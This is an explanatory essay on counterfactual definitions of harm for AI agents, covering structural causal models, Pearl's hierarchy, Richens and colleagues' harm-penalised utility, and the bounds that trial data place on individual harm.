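# Harm, intent and responsibility of AI agents when experiments cannot settle the counterfactual

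## How can two causal models agree on every experiment and still disagree?

AI safety researchers have proposed formal definitions of when an artificial agent harms someone, intends an outcome or deserves blame for it. Many compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Under such a definition, an AI system that chooses a patient's treatment harms the patient if another treatment would have left them better off. The claim about the other treatment is a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would have happened in the same case had something been different.

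The mathematics of counterfactuals comes from causal inference, the study of what follows from actions. Its main tool for counterfactuals is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s. A complete model determines the answer to any counterfactual question about its variables. But experiments rarely show which model is correct. Two models can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still differ on whether a particular patient would have recovered under a different treatment.

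### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, equations and a probability distribution. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it so that each variable has one equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors. The background factors, written e, are everything outside the model that makes a difference in a single case, such as a patient's genes or the state of their immune system that week. The equations contain no randomness, so the value of e determines the value of every variable. The probability distribution is over e. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) traces the use of such models in genetics, econometrics and electrical engineering back to the 1920s.

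An intervention, written do(A=a), sets a variable A to a value a from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the equation for A with the constant a and leaving every other equation alone. A randomised trial is a familiar real-world example, because a random draw, rather than the doctor or the patient, determines who gets the drug.

The potential outcome Y_a is the outcome a case would have under action a, written Y_a(e) when the background factors e matter. With two possible actions, every patient has two potential outcomes, Y_0 and Y_1. Only one of them occurs, and no later measurement on that patient recovers the counterfactual one.

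Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes how a model answers a counterfactual question in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. Values of e that do not fit the evidence drop out, and the rest become more probable. (Pearl calls this step abduction.)
2. Change the action, by replacing its equation with the alternative value.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the changed equation and the updated probabilities for e.

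A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues illustrates the three steps. A quarter of a population has a hidden resistance to a disease. Patients who take a drug survive if they are resistant and die if they are not. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died the drug would have saved. In the first step, the model implies that only 2.2% of this group were resistant, because doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. The second step gives everyone in the group the drug. In the third, the resistant patients survive and the rest still die, so the drug would have saved 2.2% of the group.

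The same model also answers easier questions. When doctors treated patients as they saw fit, 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. In a randomised trial, however, 25% would survive with the drug and 40% without it. Pearl's hierarchy sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is observing (how do people who take the drug fare?), the next is intervening (how would people fare if we gave them the drug?), and the highest is imagining (would this patient, who died untreated, have lived with the drug?). Answers at one level determine the answers at the levels below it, but generally not those at the levels above.

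### The coin example

In the drug example, the equations were known. A much smaller example shows what can go wrong when they are not. Let A be an action that is either 0 or 1, let e be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and let Y be the outcome, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. When nobody intervenes, a separate coin flip determines A.

In model 1, Y = e. The action does nothing.

In model 2, Y = e if A=0, and Y = 1−e if A=1. Action 1 reverses whatever the coin would have brought.

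| Coin | Probability | Model 1: Y_0 | Model 1: Y_1 | Model 2: Y_0 | Model 2: Y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under do(A=0), both models give Y=1 exactly when the coin lands 1, so the probability is 1/2. Under do(A=1), model 1 gives Y=1 when the coin lands 1 and model 2 gives it when the coin lands 0, so the probability is again 1/2 in both. A trial with a million people in each arm would find no effect of A, whichever model is true. Passive observation can't distinguish the models either, because each of the four combinations of A and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both. Forcing Y to some value doesn't help, since A does not depend on Y. The two models are interventionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities for the results of every intervention on their shared variables.

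Suppose that in one case A was 0 and Y was 1, and we want to know what Y would have been under A=1. In both models, the evidence implies that the coin landed 1. If A had been 1, model 1 would still give Y = 1, but model 2 would give Y = 1−1 = 0. The models disagree in every other case too, because changing the action would have changed nobody's outcome in model 1 and everybody's in model 2.

Bareinboim and colleagues use this pair of models, with the two actions swapped, to describe a patient S who took a treatment and died. In one model S would have died anyway, while in the other S would have lived without the treatment.

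Model 2 is an ordinary bet on a coin flip. A player guesses heads or tails and wins $100 if the guess matches the coin, or nothing if it doesn't. The choice of guess has no effect on average winnings, yet a player who lost would have been $100 better off with the other guess. Model 1 is a bet that pays out on heads whatever the player guesses. Someone could build a machine of either type, as the forum post *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* points out for a similar example, so the two models describe a real difference between mechanisms.

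A trial misses this difference because it estimates each column of the table separately. Every column holds one 0 and one 1. The models differ only in how the columns line up within a row, and nobody ever observes a whole row. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, put this in statistical terms: randomisation reveals the distribution of each potential outcome but not their joint distribution. There are also models in between. Add a second background factor that selects model 2's equation with probability q and model 1's otherwise, and a fraction q of people would have had a different outcome under the other action. The trial results stay at one half for any q from 0 to 1. (When trial results are less evenly balanced, they do put bounds on this fraction.)

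The same disagreement can arise when outcomes vary by degree. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives the example of a drug whose dose runs from 0 to 10 and a health score that varies around an average for each dose. The average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. In one model, each patient stays the same amount above or below the average as the dose changes. In a rival model, patients who score above average at doses below 5 score below average by the same amount at doses above 5, and vice versa. Because the scores spread symmetrically around the average, the two models predict identical trial results at every dose. But a patient who received dose 4 and scored 9 would have scored about 10.9 at dose 6 in the first model and 8.6 in the rival, so the higher dose would have helped in one and hurt in the other.

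All of this assumes that people know which real actions count as interventions, which can be hard to determine. For example, a pill that comes with extra attention from nurses changes two things at once. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, examine a natural-looking rule that an action counts as an intervention only if it changes the target variable as intended and leaves the model's other mechanisms as they were. They prove that the rule is circular. Any action whose results contradict the model does not qualify as an intervention, so no experiment could refute a model that fits passive observations. This objection does not affect the coin example, since its two models agree once the interventions are settled, but in practice people must judge which actions count as experiments before they can say that two models agree on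 every one.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that this kind of disagreement is the normal situation and doesn't depend on the odds cancelling neatly, as they do in the coin example. They say that, for a given true model, the level of imagining *collapses* to the level of intervening if every model that matches the true one on all experiments also matches it on all counterfactuals. Intervening collapses to observing if every model that matches the true one on all observations also matches it on all experiments. By their causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which either collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. Loosely, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one whose counterfactuals follow from experiments alone.

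The part of the proof about counterfactuals changes a model slightly. It takes two settings of the background factors that give different values for some potential outcome, and swaps those values with a small probability. In the table, this changes the rows but keeps the column totals the same. The swap is possible only if the outcome is uncertain. If Y simply copies A, each arm of a trial has only one possible result, so there is nothing to swap and experiments do settle the counterfactuals. Such models are exceptions that form a set of measure zero.

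The theorem concerns inference without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Assumptions can make a counterfactual quantity identifiable, meaning that it has the same value in every model that fits the data and the assumptions. If a doctor assumes that action 1 never makes anyone worse off, that rules out model 2, where half of all people do worse under action 1. Because the trial result was one half in both arms, it then follows that the action changed nobody's outcome.

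A trial can refute the assumption by finding worse results under action 1, but it cannot confirm it, as the coin example shows. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove more generally, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, that even with unlimited data, experiments cannot verify any assumption strong enough to license counterfactual conclusions of every kind from experimental data. De Lara concludes that the choice among counterfactual models is arbitrary, and the statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 for reasoning only about interventions. De Lara's conclusion seems right for someone who has only trial data, but it seems too strong where scientists know the mechanism, as they sometimes do in physics or molecular biology, because they can then derive the counterfactuals from the equations.

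### Fixed background factors

The ambiguity comes entirely from not knowing e. Suppose an experimenter could hold the coin at 1 and try both actions. Action 0 gives Y=1 in both models, but action 1 gives Y=1 in model 1 and Y=0 in model 2, so two runs are enough to tell the models apart. The same procedure works for larger models. Fixing e removes all randomness, so an experimenter can learn a variable's equation for that value of e by setting its causes to every combination of values and recording the results. Ibeling and Icard prove formally that experiments determine all counterfactuals in a fully deterministic model. This is because each experiment has one certain result, and certain results have only one possible joint distribution.

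Measuring e can also tell the two models apart. In the bet, the coin is still on the table afterwards, so anyone can compare players who guessed differently when the coin landed on the same side. But if any of the luck that affects the outcome goes unmeasured, the models can still disagree about that part. The explainer *What is a counterfactual?* gives the example of a game with dice, where knowing what would have happened after a different move requires knowing whether the player would have got "the same" roll or a new one.

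Nobody can fix e for a patient or measure all of it. Pearl's reason is that doctors cannot test the same patient twice, once with the treatment and once without. Trying the other drug a month later does not solve this, because the illness and the body have changed by then, and so has e.

This disagreement often doesn't matter to a health authority deciding whether to approve a drug, because it mostly needs to know how many people would recover under each policy. But judgements of harm, intent and blame concern single cases. Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), calls counterfactuals building blocks of legal and moral reasoning, and a court or an auditor examining one bad outcome has to ask what would have happened under a different action. Suppose an AI system chose action 1 and the patient did not recover. In model 1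 the choice made no difference to that patient, while in model 2 the patient would have recovered under action 0. Even a perfect record of what the system did, combined with perfect trial data on both actions, would be consistent with both models.

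## How does the counterfactual definition measure harm?

Philosophers have long defined harm using the kind of comparison the two coin models disagree on. Under the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Doing Harm*, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. A bicycle thief harms the owner, who would otherwise still have the bicycle. A doctor whose treatment fails does not harm a patient who would have died anyway.

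Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an AI system can use when choosing between actions. The formula needs a structural causal model, a utility function U that scores outcomes by how good they are for the person affected, and a default action that replaces the vague phrase "had it not occurred". The natural default is a placebo when measuring the side effects of a new drug, and the treatment a competent doctor would have given when assessing harm by a negligent one.

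### The formulas

Suppose an agent took action a and the outcome was y. Write d for the default action. The counterfactual harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y* | A=a, Y=y) × max{0, U(d, y*) − U(a, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have brought. The probability comes from Pearl's three steps, with d as the alternative action. The maximum means that only cases in which the person would have been better off count as harm. The formula for benefit, b(a, y), is the same with the two utilities swapped. (The full versions also take into account whatever the agent knew about the person beforehand.)

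Before acting, the agent doesn't know y, so it averages h over the outcomes that the action might bring to get the expected harm, E[h|a]. In the coin table, this means noting how much worse action a is than the default in each row and averaging the losses. If action 0 is the default, action 1 has an expected harm of 0 in model 1 and 1/2 in model 2.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

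Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease from which 50% of patients recover untreated. An AI system can choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a system that considers only recovery rates has no reason to prefer either. But Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would choose treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have survived untreated.

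Their causal model has three background factors. Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover untreated. Separately, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 recover if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 recover if they are not allergic. With a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and no treatment as the default, the model gives these results:

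| Action | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, since they would have recovered without treatment. Their share in the model is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, assuming that robustness and allergy are independent. A trial can't test this assumption, because robustness shows only in untreated patients and the allergy only in treated ones. If the allergy were more common among robust patients, the harm would be greater than 0.1 but the recovery rates would be the same. The figure of zero harm for treatment 1 also depends on a claim about individuals, that the drug leaves the 40% exactly as they would have been without it.

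The model also gives the harm for a single death. A patient who died after treatment 2 must have been allergic. The allergy is unrelated to robustness, so there is a 50% chance that the patient would have lived untreated, and the harm is 0.5. A patient who died after treatment 1 can't have been robust and would have died untreated, so the harm is 0.

### The trade-off between harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit add up in a simple way:

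E[U|a] − E[U|d] = E[b|a] − E[h|a]

An action's gain in expected utility over the default action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In any single case, either the harm or the benefit is zero, and benefit minus harm is the difference between the two actions' utilities. Averaging this difference over all cases gives the result. In the example, both treatments gain 0.3 over no treatment, but treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

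An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept any extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit. It also follows that a trial measures the difference between benefit and harm but not, in general, the size of either.

To make an agent care about harm, Richens and colleagues replace U with a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ=0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. At higher values it accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least 1+λ units of extra benefit. In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 at any positive λ. If treatment 1 is out of stock, the agent compares treatment 2 with no treatment, which scores 0.5. It prescribes treatment 2 if λ is below 3 and nothing if λ is above 3, even though treatment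 2 would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Whether this is too cautious is a moral question for whoever sets λ.

Computing V requires a causal model, whereas factual objectives depend only on the action and its outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every factual objective favours needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment.

### An investment assistant

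Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

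An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. The expected harm is about $158.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. It never makes the $10 trade, although the trade can only leave Alice better off. As its risk aversion increases, it lowers the multiplier from 20 to 1.6 and then cancels the investment altogether. It does this because the variance includes market swings that the assistant doesn't cause, and cancelling is the only way to remove them.

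A harm-averse assistant makes the $10 trade if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, just like the assistant that maximises returns, so harm aversion does not protect Alice from large gambles unless λ is high. The harm-averse assistant never cancels, because cancelling would harm Alice whenever the market would have paid more than $80.

The counterfactuals in this example are unusually certain because, as in the coin bet, anyone can check the chance outcome afterwards. Here that outcome is the market's return, which determines what Alice would have earned under each option, assuming her trades are too small to move prices.

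### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used the dose model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomised trials. The model predicts how much more patients improve than they would on a placebo, measured in points on a standard symptom scale. The average improvement is 8.1 points at 10 mg a day, peaks at 10.4 at 19.3 mg, and falls to 8.8 at 30 mg.

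If the default is to give no drug, a harm aversion of λ=100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. The drug's benefit changes little near its peak, but expected harm rises steeply there. Lowering the dose further, to about 16.3 mg, cuts expected harm by 90% and reduces the drug's effect by only 2%.

These harm figures depend on the model's assumption that the part of each patient's score unrelated to the drug would be the same at every dose. That part therefore cancels when the formula compares the same patient's outcomes with and without the drug. The remaining expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points by the paper's formula, so even λ=100 gives a penalty of only half a point.

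The trials do not support such a low figure by themselves. Patients within a single trial group varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 to 29 points. If a patient's scores with and without the drug were instead unrelated, and both followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 points, about 38% of patients would do worse on the drug and the expected harm would be about 9 points. That assumption is probably wrong too, because some patients are surely more ill than others whichever treatment they get, but the trial averages are compatible with both assumptions.

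The small variation that remains in the model comes from two variances, 0.03 and 0.10. Richens and colleagues treat these as differences in how patients respond, but in Crippa and Orsini's analysis they describe uncertainty about the average response. The dose study is therefore better read as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about the harms of aripiprazole.

More data on antipsychotics would not remove the need for such assumptions. *Understanding variability* describes two analyses of the same 17,202 trial patients. The earlier one assumed that placebo and treatment effects were positively correlated, and found that responses varied less on the drugs than on placebo. The later one concluded that the correlation was negative, and found that responses varied more on the drugs.

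### The default action

The default action is important to the definition, partly because it is needed to answer an old objection. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Alice harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default here is not giving Bob the clubs, so the harm is zero. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be handing them over, and keeping them would harm him.

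The same reasoning applies to a patient who dies untreated. If a passing stranger failed to help, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, that treatment is the default. It would have cured 60% of the patients who die without it, so the harm is 0.6. The harm differs only because the doctor had a duty to treat the patient and the stranger did not.

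Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They compare it to the control group in a trial. Measuring a drug's effectiveness requires choosing something to compare it with, and the formula for a treatment effect doesn't determine the right comparison. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes a related revision in philosophy, in which only relevant alternatives count.

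Under this definition, the default action never causes harm, because the formula compares it with itself. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern consider this a serious flaw. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine that triggers a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, yet the definition puts the harm at zero if prescribing the medicine was the default. Their own definition uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the recommended action. To find out whether the medicine itself did harm, they say, one should compare it with no treatment.

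That answer works for someone judging a past case, who can choose the comparison to suit the question, but less well for an AI system that needs a default before it acts. Suppose that clinical guidelines recommend treatment 2 and the designers make it the default. Treatment 2 now has an expected harm of zero. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16, because 20% of patients die under it and 80% of those would have recovered under treatment 2. A harm-averse agent would then choose treatment 2, reversing the choice it made when the default was no treatment, even though the patients and drugs are the same.

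Defaults that move over time can cause trouble as well. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in their own *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply to this line of work, describe three options for tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

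Their rule is to adopt a new treatment if it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current standard of care. Strong antibiotics pass this test against no treatment, and weak antibiotics pass it against strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so doctors following the rule would return to no treatment and repeat the cycle.

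This is a good argument against updating the default after every comparison. It has less force against Richens and colleagues' rule, because Sawant and Stensrud count how many patients a treatment harms and ignore how badly it harms them. With a fixed default and a fixed utility function, every action has a single expected value of V, so the ranking of actions can't be circular. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove more generally that utilities that depend on counterfactual outcomes satisfy the standard consistency axioms of decision theory, as long as the agent ranks whole sets of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur.

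### Preemption and causal paths

Choosing a default doesn't help when a second cause would have had the same effect, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, notes that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the comparative account, and perhaps the concept of harm itself.

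Richens and colleagues respond with a version of their formula that counts only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by stopping Eve from taking them. To measure the direct harm, the formula changes Alice's action to the default but keeps Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Neither Alice nor Eve then steals the clubs, so Bob keeps them, and the direct harm is 1 if having the clubs is worth 1 to him. This is a nested counterfactual because one variable (Eve's behaviour) takes the value it has under one action while the rest of the model assumes another.

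The choice of paths can matter in medicine too. If the untreated patients in a trial receive extra nursing, comparing the two groups as they are gives the total benefit of being assigned the drug. To find the drug's direct benefit, one has to exclude the path through nursing.

It is difficult to know which paths to count. Richens and colleagues discuss two stories with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. If the possible outcomes for Bob have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, then in both stories the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. They use the direct harm for the theft, concluding that Alice harmed Bob, and the total harm for the shooting, concluding that she did not.

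Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the verdict they want, and ask for a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who study causal effects along particular paths also have to specify which paths they mean, and that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous until someone does. They seem right about the ambiguity, but their reply also implies that no rule based on the causal model alone could produce both verdicts, since the two stories share one model. The designers of an AI system that used the path-dependent formula would have to choose the paths for it, as they do the default action and λ.

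## How far can a harm verdict move between models that fit the same experiments?

The harm figures for the two treatments, 0 and 0.1, came from one causal model of how patients respond. Other models fit the same recovery rates but give different figures, even with the same default action and utilities. The recovery rates still limit the range of possible harm figures, and these limits show how much of a harm verdict comes from the evidence and how much from the model.

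### What trial results allow

As before, Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if the patient dies, and the default is no treatment. The expected harm of treatment a is P(Y_0=1, Y_a=0), the share of patients who would recover untreated but die if treated. Trials measure only P(Y_0=1), the recovery rate without treatment, and P(Y_a=1), the recovery rate with it.

Every harmed patient would recover untreated, so the harm can't exceed P(Y_0=1). Every harmed patient also dies if treated, so it can't exceed P(Y_a=0) either. For the lower limit, consider everyone who would recover untreated. Those whom the treatment does not harm recover with it too, so there are at most P(Y_a=1) of them, and the harmed patients must make up any difference. This gives

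max{0, P(Y_0=1) − P(Y_a=1)} ≤ P(Y_0=1, Y_a=0) ≤ min{P(Y_0=1), P(Y_a=0)}

Tian and Pearl (2000) showed in *Probabilities of Causation* that these limits are sharp. Each limit is reached by some model that fits the experiments, so tightening them requires more data or more assumptions.

In the running example, 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with either treatment. The expected harm of each treatment therefore lies between 0 and 0.2. For treatment 2, the answer depends on which patients have the allergy. Three models cover the range:

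| Who is allergic | Recover either way | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated (harm) | Die either way | Chance that a patient who died after treatment would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who aren't robust | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Robust and other patients equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Only robust patients | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

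All three models give the same recovery rates. The last column is the harm divided by 0.2, the share of patients who die after treatment. The recovery rates therefore leave the verdict on a single death completely undetermined, even though the harm to the whole population can't exceed 0.2.

The choice of model also changes what a harm-averse agent does. If treatment 2 is the only one available, the agent never withholds it in the first model, but withholds it at any λ above 3 in the second and above 1.5 in the third. The ranking of the two treatments can change too. Treatment 1 might stop some robust patients from recovering, which would put its harm at 0.2, while the allergic reaction to treatment 2 might affect only patients who would have died anyway. That combination fits the trials exactly as well as the model Richens and colleagues chose, but reverses their conclusion.

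### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues use this freedom to prove that factual objectives favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment (Theorem 4). A factual objective scores each action by the expected value of some function J of the action, the outcome and whatever the agent knew beforehand. Ordinary rewards in reinforcement learning have this form. In their terms, an action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, and an objective is strictly harmful if a policy that maximises it can choose such an action.

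The theorem covers every factual objective, but it requires a default action and two other actions whose utilities overlap, meaning that each action's best outcome is better than any other action's worst outcome.

The running example is enough to show how the proof works. It begins with an environment M0 in which a patient's potential outcomes are independent of each other, so that both treatments have an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Two further environments, M+ and M−, change only the way treatment 1's outcomes line up with the untreated outcomes:

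| Environment | Recovery rate, both treatments | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M− | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| M0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M+ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expected value of J depends only on the recovery rates, so J ranks the treatments the same way in M+ and M−. J is strictly harmful in M+ if it favours treatment 1, in M− if it favours treatment 2, and in both if it ranks them equally, because a policy that maximises J may then choose either treatment. When the two actions cause different amounts of harm, the proof equalises the amounts by randomly mixing the more harmful action with the default action.

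The argument works only if the agent can't choose the default action. The default's expected harm is always zero, so it is never strictly harmful, and an objective that rewarded choosing it would be safe in every environment. Such an objective would be useless in medicine. The theorem therefore applies to choices among the other actions, such as when a doctor has to pick one of two treatments.

An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility V chooses correctly in both environments, treatment 2 in M+ and treatment 1 in M−, but only if someone gives it the correct model. M+ and M− predict the same results for every trial and every observation, so an agent that learned its model from data would learn the same one in both environments and choose wrongly in one of them. Richens and colleagues stress that factual objectives fail even if the agent retrains after the change, but in this pair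 of environments retraining wouldn't help a harm-averse agent either. The theorem shows that avoiding this kind of harm takes information that neither outcome data nor a change of objective can supply.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge much of this in an appendix. They write that their results, taken at face value, assume knowledge of the causal model, and that this is unlikely in complex domains. They make two suggestions. One is to learn approximate causal models with deep learning, which has given promising results in areas such as medical imaging. Such a model could still not distinguish M+ from M− unless its designers built in the right assumptions. The other is to replace the harm in V with its upper limit, which ensures that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its λ permits. In the running example, though, the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so the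 agent is again indifferent between them. (Other decision rules use the limits differently, and a later section compares them.)

### Assumptions about how outcomes go together

The simplest way to narrow the range is to assume monotonicity, as in the coin example, meaning that the treatment never hurts anyone. The harm is then 0 and the benefit equals the difference in recovery rates, 0.3. Because the assumption itself rules out harm, this result is only as credible as the medical reasons for believing the assumption.

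Tian and Pearl derived a partial test of the assumption that the treatment never hurts anyone, using data on patients who choose their own treatment. If the assumption holds, a population in which some people take the treatment must recover at a rate between 50% and 80%, so a rate of 90% would refute it.

Weaker assumptions concern the correlation between the two potential outcomes. If the two outcomes are independent, the harm is exactly 0.1. Wu and Wang report that it is often reasonable to assume a positive correlation, meaning that patients who would do well untreated also tend to do well when treated. That assumption limits the harm to between 0 and 0.1, half the original range. But it could be false for a drug that causes dangerous reactions mainly in people with strong immune systems, and the recovery rates would not show this.

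### Covariates

Covariates are characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age or a test result. They can narrow the range without any assumption about how the potential outcomes go together. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the sharp limits come from calculating the limits separately for each kind of patient and then averaging. Imagine a blood test that splits the patients in the running example into two equal groups:

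| Test result | Recover untreated | Recover if treated | Minimum harm | Maximum harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall recovery rates haven't changed, but the trial now proves that at least 10% of patients would recover untreated and die if treated.

Kallus also proves that the range shrinks to a single value only if the covariates predict the outcome with certainty under at least one of the actions for almost every kind of patient. A perfect test for robustness would meet this condition, because it would show exactly who recovers untreated. In a simulation with equal average outcomes under both actions, the range narrowed from between 0 and 0.5 to the single value 0.25 as the covariates became more predictive.

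Real covariates are usually much weaker. Kallus analysed a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with publicly and privately run job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average rate of re-employment within six months. The minimum harm from this switch was zero without covariates but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people who would have found work under the private programme would stay unemployed under the public one.

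This method can prove harm only when some recognisable group does worse on average, which a trial can show without any counterfactuals. It misses harm that is spread evenly across the recorded groups. Wu and Wang describe two groups of patients, each with a survival rate of 40% untreated and 60% treated. The treatment harms nobody in one group and 30% of the other, and no trial would reveal the difference.

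### Combining trials with observational data

Data from outside a trial can add information because people often choose treatments for reasons that the trial didn't record. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) explains why such data can raise the lower limit on harm. If a patient would die under a policy of treating everyone but survive under another policy, the other policy must leave that patient untreated, so the patient is someone who would live untreated and die if treated. The share of patients harmed by treatment is therefore at least the death rate under treating everyone minus the death rate under the other policy.

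In the running example, 20% of patients die if everyone is treated. If only 10% die when patients choose for themselves, the harm is at least 0.1. Some patients must be avoiding a treatment that would kill them, perhaps because they know they are allergic.

Tian and Pearl apply similar reasoning to an invented lawsuit over the death of a man who chose to take a drug. In a trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in every 1,000 died without it. Outside the trial, half of all patients chose the drug. Of those who took it, 2 in every 1,000 died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who didn't.

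Non-users who died therefore made up 14 in every 1,000 of the whole population. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 would also die if nobody took the drug. The non-users account for all of those deaths, so every user who died would have lived without the drug. The probability that the drug was necessary for this man's death is therefore 100%. For someone whom the trial had assigned to the drug, the trial results alone would show only that this probability is at least 12.5%.

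Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. If 15 in every 1,000 untreated patients in the trial had died instead of 14, the lower limit would fall from 100% to 0%. The method also assumes that both datasets describe the same population. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) adds that the people in the observational data must resemble the person in question in how their choices relate to their potential outcomes.

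When choices depend only on recorded information, observational data add nothing to a trial that recorded the same information. For example, if an AI system assigns treatments using only a patient's file, its logs, however long, would not narrow the range left by a trial that recorded the same file.

### Recording the cause of death

The two treatments seemed indistinguishable because the trials recorded only whether patients recovered. If doctors also recorded the cause of death, an ordinary trial could tell the treatments apart, because patients who die after treatment 1 die of the disease, while those who die after treatment 2 die of an allergic reaction. A factual objective that penalises allergic deaths would then favour treatment 1. Doctors who prefer treatment 1 may largely have these allergic deaths in mind.

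But the cause of death doesn't show who would have lived untreated. The 20% of patients who die of an allergic reaction might all have died of the disease otherwise, or might all have recovered, so the harm of treatment 2 still ranges from 0 to 0.2. The same is true of treatment 1, because a drug can weaken a patient's defences so that the disease kills them.

More detailed outcomes don't remove the problem in general. The tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud has six grades of outcome, from death to a cure without side effects. Even so, the trial comparing strong antibiotics with no treatment shows only that between half and two-thirds of patients would do better on the antibiotics.

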